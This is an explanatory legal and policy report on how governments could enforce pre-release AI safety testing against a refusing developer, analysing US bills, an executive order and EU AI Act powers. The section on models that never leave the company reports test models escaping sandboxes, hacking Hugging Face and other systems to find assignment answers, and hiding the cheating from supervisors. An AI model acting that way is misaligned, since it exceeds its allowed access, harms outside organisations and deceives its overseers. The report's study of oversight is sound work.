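# Enforcing pre-deployment AI safety requirements against developers who refuse to comply

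## What developers can be required to show before release, and how they refuse

Pre-deployment safety requirements are legal duties that a company must meet before it puts a product into use. Makers of drugs and aircraft have had such duties for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), they concern mainly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a few companies can afford to train. A law may require the developer of such a model to publish an account of its risks, tell a regulator that the model exists, submit it for testing, or wait for permission to release it. Each of these is a safety demonstration duty, meaning that the developer must show something about the model's safety, or submit the model for testing, before release.

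Release, or deployment, normally means making a model available to people outside the company. Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that many governance proposals overlook internal deployment, where a company uses an unreleased model itself. Only some laws cover it.

### Four kinds of duty

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades AI governance in tiers, counts "approval, licensing or filing requirements" as a single indicator. For an enforcer, these requirements differ greatly in who has to prove what once a developer stops cooperating.

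The lightest duty is to publish. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys it. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have made the largest developers disclose, before release, which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The developer does not have to persuade anyone, and if the document is thin or false, the government has to prove that, largely with evidence that the developer holds. A failure to publish is easier to prove, since anyone can see that nothing was published, but it is no evidence either way about the model.

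Notification means telling a regulator that a model exists or is on its way. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation. The company may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it bears the burden of proof. A company that stays silent is a harder problem because, although the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, it may not know that the model exists.

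A duty to give access goes further, because it gives government or private testers the model itself. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill of July 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the software to run it at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill does not make release conditional on government approval or completed tests. This leaves the government to find any problems with the model. If a developer withholds the model, the regulator can easily prove that it did so, but cannot show that the model is dangerous, because the tests that might have shown this never took place.

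Premarket approval shifts the burden of proof to the developer. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. A developer that stays silent is treated as not having applied, so release remains unlawful. In court, the regulator needs to prove only that the product is on the market without approval.

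Approval laws also have to settle what happens if the regulator doesn't decide in time. If the application then succeeds by default, an uncooperative sponsor can gain by stalling. Congress passed the American drug law of 1938 after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. If the agency did nothing in that time, the company could start selling it. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days, required proof of effectiveness as well as safety, and barred sales until the agency approved the drug.

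A government may also introduce the duties in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a sequence in which companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and may eventually need prior approval, as they do for rocket launches. The later duties depend on notification, and a failure to notify is the hardest breach to detect.

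### Forms of refusal

An open refusal is the easiest kind to prove because the developer supplies the evidence. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Testing by the institute is voluntary, so neither company broke a law. If a statute required testing, the same decision would plainly violate it.

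Withholding material is harder to catch. The developer takes part in the review but hands over an early version of the model, leaves out unfavorable test results, or later releases something different from what the testers saw. *Certified Safe* cites the warning example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, and gave regulators technical-sounding explanations for the discrepancy. The regulators learned the truth in August 2015, when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them.

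A developer can also deny that the law covers it, and may do so in good faith. Warner's bill would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks posing serious risks, and reasonable engineers could disagree about which models those are. Only tests can settle whether a model has the capabilities that bring it under the law, so the enforcer cannot resolve the dispute while the developer refuses testing.

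Two other forms of refusal depend on when the developer releases its model. A developer may submit the model for review and then release it before the review is finished. This is illegal under an approval law but may be lawful under an access law, and Warner's bill does not specify what happens if the testers need longer than 21 days. A developer may also release a model after the regulator has rejected it, which is a clear violation but can only happen where the regulator has the power to reject models. In January 2018, the satellite start-up Swarm Technologies similarly put four small satellites into orbit after the US Federal Communications Commission had turned down its application.

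Finally, a developer may leave the jurisdiction. It can move the release, the staff or the whole company abroad, or withdraw from one country's market while users there still reach the model over the internet. The duty may still apply legally, but the regulator loses access to the offices, bank accounts and executives its sanctions depend on. A developer can also combine these forms of refusal, for instance by disputing for some months whether the requirement applies, then offering partial access, then releasing before the review is over.

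### Four legal terms

An *administrative order* is a binding command that an agency issues without first going to court. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency administrative order to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

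An *injunction* is a court order to do or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending, and a temporary restraining order covers the days before the court rules on a preliminary injunction.

A *civil penalty* is money a violator owes the government that requires no criminal conviction. Many statutes impose it per violation or per day.

*Contempt* is disobedience of a court order. The court can punish it, or try to end it, with fines or imprisonment.

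In the United States, the four often arise in sequence. If a company ignores an agency's order, the agency will usually have to ask a court to enforce it, and the company risks contempt only once the court has issued its own order.

### The law in December 2026

No US federal law requires AI developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. For a few weeks in spring 2026, the government seemed to be moving towards such a requirement. According to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the Trump administration was considering requiring government clearance for certain frontier models, and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to FDA review.

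Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the NSA's director decides using classified benchmarks. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Developers can therefore decline without violating the order, and the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps in coverage if major developers do so.

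Outsiders may never learn whether a developer has refused a review. The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. Neither the administration nor the companies have to disclose a review's results, or even whether a company took part, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. When a nonprofit sued for the key documents, the administration declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't infer refusal from a developer's silence, because developers who cooperate may also say nothing.

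Participation in pre-release testing appears broad. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before public release. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The second federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory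 requirements. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) notes that it also names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise, but the accord gives no agency anything to enforce.

The US government can still stop a model. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and the company disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* recounts. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. But this power over exports did not depend on Anthropic having failed to show anything, and it gives the government no general way to act against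 a developer that skips an evaluation.

California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws that rely on publication, incident reports and audits rather than prior approval. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The EU AI Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, including evaluation and risk mitigation for the most capable models, but developers do not need approval before putting a model on the market. The Commission can also demand information and restrict a model.

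Congress has enacted nothing to change this. The FRONTIER Act, which would require published safety plans and review by licensed private assessors, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends will lapse. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto bills. On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) still found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation.

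### The case for approval

Academic proposals have long gone further than legislation. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and a way to secure compliance, with licences as one option. A year later, *Certified Safe* set out a full licensing scheme modelled on the certification of new aircraft types. A company would need authorisation before training any model above a computation threshold. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for deployment and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. The regulator would then repeat a sample of the experiments with full access to the model and issue a document listing the permitted uses, and any other deployment would be illegal.

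One argument for an approval requirement is practical. Few companies can train these models, and they develop them in similar stages, so a regulator would have few firms to watch and obvious points at which to intervene. The stronger argument is that a developer knows far more about its model than the government does, and an approval requirement gives it a reason to share that knowledge, because it cannot lawfully sell the model without doing so. A later paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), argues that approval regulation is constitutional, in part because its procedures would protect aggrieved developers.

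*Certified Safe*, which advocates approval regulation, grades each obstacle to it as shallow, blurry or deep. A deep obstacle needs significant further work if approval regulation is to succeed. The paper rates fraudulent test results as blurry and unsanctioned deployment, which includes secret internal use and substituting another model for the approved one, as deep. It rates secret training as shallow, partly because large data centres already had to report their location and capacity to the federal government. Those reporting rules came from a 2023 executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025, which weakens the case for that rating.

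Much of this worry is about companies that hide what they are doing. When a company refuses openly, the enforcer already knows about the refusal, and the difficulty is making the company comply in time.

### Developer D

Suppose Congress has made pre-release evaluation compulsory. Developer D, an American company as large as the leading labs, refuses to have its new frontier model evaluated and says it will release the model in ten days. That is less than half the testing period in Warner's bill and a third of the maximum in the executive order, so even if D agreed to the evaluation immediately, testers could not have the model for the full period before the announced release date.

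In one version of the case, D offers the model through its own servers and keeps control of the weights. An order that arrives two days late can still be mostly effective, because D can switch the model off.

In the other version, D publishes the model's weights in an open-weight release, so anyone can copy, run and alter them. If an order arrives two days late, there will already be copies on machines that D does not own and cannot reach. D may also have a better argument that the law does not apply to it. According to Nolan, the voluntary framework of August 2026 covers closed models and appears to exclude open-weight ones. If Congress copied that definition into a statute, D could escape the duty by publishing the weights.

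## What the law must say for refusal to be a violation

Whether Developer D breaks the law by releasing a model without an evaluation depends on how Congress worded the duty. A statute can forbid anyone to release a model that hasn't been evaluated. If it only orders developers to have their models evaluated, D's refusal is illegal but the release itself may not be. A judge deciding whether to stop the release will want to know which law it would break.

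### Drug law: selling without approval is the offence

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act takes the first approach. Section 505(a) forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce "unless an approval of an application" is in effect for it. Section 301(d) lists a breach of section 505 as a prohibited act, which allows the government to seek an injunction or prosecute.

The government has to prove that the product is a new drug, that the defendant put it into interstate commerce, and that no approval was in effect. It can prove the last point from the FDA's own files. It does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous, and testimony from satisfied patients does not help the seller. Safety matters only because the definition of a "new drug" excludes drugs that qualified experts generally recognise as safe and effective. That exception is narrow, because the Supreme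 Court held in 1973 that general recognition of effectiveness requires at least as much evidence as approval does. Sellers without an approval therefore often argue that their product is not a drug, as clinics offering stem-cell treatments have done.

Removing a dangerous product can take years when the government has to prove risk, as it does for dietary supplements. Under a 1994 amendment to the same Act, most supplements need no approval. To remove one as unsafe, the FDA has to show a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury", and the government bears the burden of proof on every element. The agency first proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, in 1997. Its ban took effect in 2004, and a manufacturer challenged it in court until the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007. Metabolife, a leading seller, had thousands of customer complaints that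 it did not hand over until 2002, and it could keep selling while the agency looked for evidence elsewhere.

Some AI proposals resemble the supplement rule. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September 2026 wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. Unless such a law treats an untested model as unsafe, the government would have to show that D's model is unsafe without having tested it.

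### The AI bills clause by clause

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to the drug-law wording but does not require approval. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Section 4(b) would bar anyone who does not comply from deploying a model. The department would report the risks it finds, but a compliant developer could release its model regardless of the findings.

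This wording works well against an open refuser like D, because the government needs to prove only that D deployed the model without taking part. It works less well against a developer that cooperates slowly, because S. 2938 does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for handing over material and no waiting period before release. A developer that enrols and answers each request but releases the model before the testers finish has a good argument that it complied.

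Warner's S. 5061, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), does set a deadline. A provider violates section 3(c) if it introduces a frontier model into commerce without having given the NSA access at least 21 days earlier. But enforcement starts only after the release. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, has to determine that the provider introduced the model unlawfully, and then notifies the Attorney General. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the provider seven days to cure the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. D could apparently offer its model to the public until the last of those seven days, then withdraw it, give the NSA access, and owe nothing.

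The cure doesn't work for an open-weight release, because D can't withdraw copies that other people have made. The fine may not apply either, because it runs for each day that a model "controlled by that person" is available, and D would argue that it lost control of the weights when it published them. S. 5061 also requires providers to register a model before release, but its fine applies only to the access duty. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Warner has since introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim.

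The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could not block a deployment, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

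Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, fully follows the drug-law model. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and each model would need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. They would also need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill would pause development of the most powerful systems until a new department had staff and safety rules. During that pause, D's refusal to be evaluated would hardly matter, because developing the model would already be unlawful.

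The table sets these measures beside the FRONTIER Act, which has two separate duties that matter here.

| Measure | What the company must do | Release without doing it | Must a regulator approve? | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, sections 301(d) and 505(a) | Obtain an approval | Unlawful | Yes | Human trials need separate clearance |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Take part in testing and supply material on request | Unlawful | No | The duty applies from training; the ban covers only deployment |
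| S. 5061 (Warner) | Give the NSA access 21 days ahead | Unlawful, but curable within seven days of notice | No | None for models kept in-house |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Retain an IVO and give it access | No ban on release | No | Covers internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Unlawful | No | Covers development and operation |
| Sanders–Casar | Obtain authorisation and approval | Unlawful | Yes | Covers development |

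### The gap between refusal and suspension

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these bills, and its treatment of refusal is the hardest to follow. The July 2026 text requires the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor. Section 5(e) requires them to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

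Suppose D is large enough for this duty to apply and refuses to hire an IVO. It owes a civil penalty for every day of refusal, and the Attorney General can sue for an injunction "ensuring compliance" with section 5. A court could order D to retain an assessor and open its records. But section 5 does not make release conditional on either step, and D can release its model while the lawsuit is pending.

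Even full compliance would not guarantee a check before release. The IVO assesses the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation, and must report at least every six months, but the FRONTIER Act does not require a report on each new model before it comes out. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time, though the bill again attaches no ban on release to such an order. The duty also does not begin until at least a year after the government licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on work, so a refusal before then would not violate section 5.

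The Attorney General could ask the court to keep D's model off the market until an IVO has examined the company. Judges have some freedom to shape an order so that it works, and an order to hire an assessor achieves little if D releases the model in the meantime. D would reply that section 5 does not prohibit release, so a ban goes beyond "ensuring compliance" with it. D would also cite section 8(l), which makes the Act's emergency order the only way a federal officer may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government's lawyers stress the danger to persuade the judge, their request starts to look like an action that only the Secretary of Commerce may take. On the current text, D has the better argument.

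The Act contains one flat bar, in section 4(k), under which a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The Attorney General can seek an injunction here too, and this one could lawfully stop a release because the release itself would breach the section. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so D could file it quickly and still refuse every assessment. The specified penalty is also the smallest in the FRONTIER Act, at $10,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for refusing an IVO.

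D's own promises might also bar it from releasing an untested model. Section 4(a) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework must explain how the company decides whether to deploy a model. If D's framework commits it to outside testing before every release, releasing an untested model violates section 4, and a court could order D to keep that commitment. D can avoid this by rewriting the framework first, since the bill gives it 30 days after a material change to publish its reasons. The Under Secretary could try to prevent that by making outside testing before release a minimum requirement for every framework. Developers would probably challenge the rule as a licensing scheme that Congress had not enacted.

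### Whether refusal can be evidence of risk

To suspend a model under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce must find that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This finding is separate from any finding that the developer broke section 5. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading control. Could the Secretary base this finding on D's refusal?

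The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which helps the government more than the word "imminent" suggests, because the risk has to exist now but the disaster need not be close. For a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination and can act without a technical assessment. Courts in civil cases may infer that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. Similarly, if D's previous model gave substantial help with cyberattacks and its new one is more capable, D's refusal to show its safeguards makes it more reasonable to conclude that they are inadequate. The Secretary could then tailor the order to the refusal, for example by ending it if D passes an independent test, because section 8 allows restrictions that depend on "specified safeguards" and requires every order to state what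 would end it.

D would reply that the Secretary can learn nothing about what the model can do from a company's refusal of an assessor. The order must describe with reasonable particularity the circumstances from which the risk arises, and if D asks for a hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing adequate evidence. A developer may also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as fear for its trade secrets or distrust of the available assessors. Congress would have set a specific penalty for refusing an IVO, and if refusal alone also justified suspension, the assessment duty would amount to a licence requirement that the bill does not contain.

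Refusal can even make a longer suspension harder to impose. If the Secretary has published methods for judging this kind of risk, a final order needs a technical assessment that applies them. Where those methods involve running the model, D can prevent the assessment by withholding the model. Government testers can use the model like anyone else once D offers it to the public, but that is too late for an open-weight release.

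Refusal alone would probably not support a final order, and a careful Secretary would not rely on it alone even for a provisional one. But refusal would add real weight to other evidence, such as test results for the previous model, an incident report or an employee's warning. The government would need that evidence before D announced its release, because ten days is very little time to collect it.

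### Who and what the laws cover

All of this assumes that the law covers D and its model. A developer that doesn't want to refuse openly can look for a definition that excludes it.

S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both cover models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A model that took 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls outside both, however capable it is. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Neither definition mentions the computation that a larger model used to produce training data for a smaller one, so a developer could argue that this computation doesn't count. Regulators also can't easily adjust the definitions as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act authorises the Under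 Secretary to raise the threshold but not to lower it, and under S. 2938 a new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it.

S. 5061 avoids this problem with its capability test. A new board would develop the technical evaluations that decide which capabilities count, and a provider could formally contest the need to register. But what a capability test covers depends heavily on its exact wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition covered a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

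Suppose a second company does some light fine-tuning on an open-weight model that was above the threshold. S. 2938 covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so the parties would still have to argue over how much modification is substantial. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model, and the second company would argue that somebody else trained the model and it did only the last fraction of the training.

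Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a third party a model for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment. This protects outside testing, but it also gives companies a reason to describe an ordinary launch as research. A court would look at who got access and what they did with it, and a "research preview" with a million paying users would not qualify. S. 2938 has no such exception. It treats any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, including an open-source release and, read literally, giving the model to a private safety tester.

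**A limited preview.** If D offers the model to 50 corporate customers under a confidentiality agreement, it has deployed the model under both of those bills. If the confidentiality is for security reasons, the FRONTIER Act lets D delay publishing its transparency report, but the Under Secretary must have the report by the time the preview starts. It is less certain whether the preview triggers the access duty in S. 5061. That duty applies when a provider "introduces" a model into commerce, which seems to include a private sale, but the clause's heading refers to "public release". D would rely on the heading, though courts generally give the operative words more weight.

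The duty to retain an IVO applies only to a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up that has spent $15 billion but has almost no revenue is therefore exempt, and if its revenue is no more than $50 million, it doesn't have to file the disclosure statement either. The FRONTIER Act defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

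The July text also has drafting errors that a determined developer could exploit. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to a computing threshold in "subsection (l)" of section 2, but section 2 has no subsection (l). The threshold is in paragraph (12), and *l* is the twelfth letter, so the drafters evidently renumbered the section and missed this reference. A court would almost certainly read the clause as they intended, but D only needs the argument to last ten days.

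### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand AI agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. It says the agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

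The harm came from a test, so a duty triggered by release would not have applied. Warner's 21-day period is counted back from the model's introduction into commerce, so it never begins for a model that stays in the laboratory. The ban in S. 2938 would not have applied either, because OpenAI had not given anyone outside the company access. The bill's duty to take part in testing would have applied, because it covers a developer from the start of a training run. The Department of Energy could have asked for the model's weights months before any release and treated a refusal as a violation.

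Testing outside the developer's premises raises the same difficulty. MeriTalk also describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from third-party evaluation environments and got into the real systems of three organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to an evaluator is not deployment, so the transparency report required at release would not have been due.

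Other parts of the FRONTIER Act do apply to internal use. The IVO's assessment must cover it, large developers must send the Under Secretary a summary of its risks every three months, and an emergency order can suspend it. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and the definition includes loss of control of a model. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, this covers any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, even if it does no harm. That seems right, but the bill does not define loss of control. As a warning about loose definitions, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

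A developer could also make the weak argument that an unreleased model is not a "frontier model", because the Act covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". But the Act repeatedly regulates internal use, and those clauses would have almost nothing to apply to if a model had to be on the market first.

In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. That duty would have applied before the July test only if "internal deployment" included testing, which a drafter would have to spell out. Sanders and Casar avoid the question by requiring authorisation to develop the model. However, the earlier the duty starts, the harder it is to detect a violation. Anyone can tell that D has released a model, but if D begins using one internally without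 permission, the regulator may learn of it only from D, from an employee, or from another company whose systems the model gets into.

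## Getting information and model access from an unwilling developer

If Developer D turns the testers away, the regulator needs other evidence, and D holds most of it, including earlier test results, internal memos and launch plans. The European Union has the most detailed powers for getting such material from an AI developer, and it began using them in August 2026.

### Informal requests

Regulators usually ask informally first, and a developer that ignores them risks little more than a formal demand. In spring 2026 the European Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission couldn't yet compel either company, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only began on 2 August.

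In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Act does not require it to hold these talks first. A regulator can use them to learn which documents exist, so that it can later demand them by name, but a developer can also use them to put off a binding deadline for months.

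### Binding requests under Article 91

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that the Act already requires a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum reply period, so the Commission could give D only a few days if it had good reason to hurry. The provider or its representative "shall supply" the information. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

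The EU's Court of Justice held in a 1989 competition case brought by the chemicals company Orkem that the Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, but cannot make it admit an infringement. The Commission should therefore ask D when it last tested whether its model would help with biological weapons and what the results were, not whether it broke the Act.

*Article 101* sets the fine for failing to comply with a request at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. To impose a fine, the European Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and hear its response. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure, gives the company at least 21 days to respond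 in writing. D plans to release its model in ten days, so the Commission could not fine it for not answering a request before the release.

The fine also doesn't increase with each day the developer refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but doesn't expressly authorize the Commission to impose them on model providers. A rich developer might pay the fine and still withhold its documents, although the Commission could presumably send a new request and fine the company again for ignoring it.

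### Simple requests and requests by decision

Under EU competition law, the Commission has long had two ways to request information from a company. The company need not answer a *simple request*, but the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. It must answer a *request by decision*, which it can challenge in the EU courts. Article 75a, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, makes the same distinction for certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them. Article 91 covers the models and has only one kind of request, which the provider must answer.

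The AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also called them simple requests, as quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. A company that ignored one could argue that the title made answering look optional.

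That argument should fail on the text of Article 91, and the law-firm analysis published by Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. But the company could point out that an Article 91 request must warn of fines for bad answers, whereas a request for access to a model must warn of fines for refusing. A court might doubt that a company misled by the title had been negligent, or might reduce its fine. The Commission can easily avoid the problem by dropping the title and stating in the letter that a reply is compulsory.

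### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on the 26th. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026).

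In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The safety questions covered how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The AI Office enclosed guidance on conducting outside evaluations, which makes it harder for a recipient to claim later that it didn't know what the Commission expected.

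According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks. But that number is the Commission's total for both groups, so Virkkunen's figure of about 20 is the better estimate of how many had stayed out of the talks. Some of these companies may have believed that the Act did not cover them.

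Few developers could plausibly claim that they were unable to write the summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four a passing grade. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The Act does give developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, so they have a defence for those models.

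The companies answered the safety questions, and on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, a problem that information requests cannot fix. She said a formal investigation could follow.

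### Access to the model under Article 92

*Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, on either of two grounds. The first is to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, and D's silence would clearly meet that test. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The second ground is quicker because it requires no earlier request for documents, but it covers only models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

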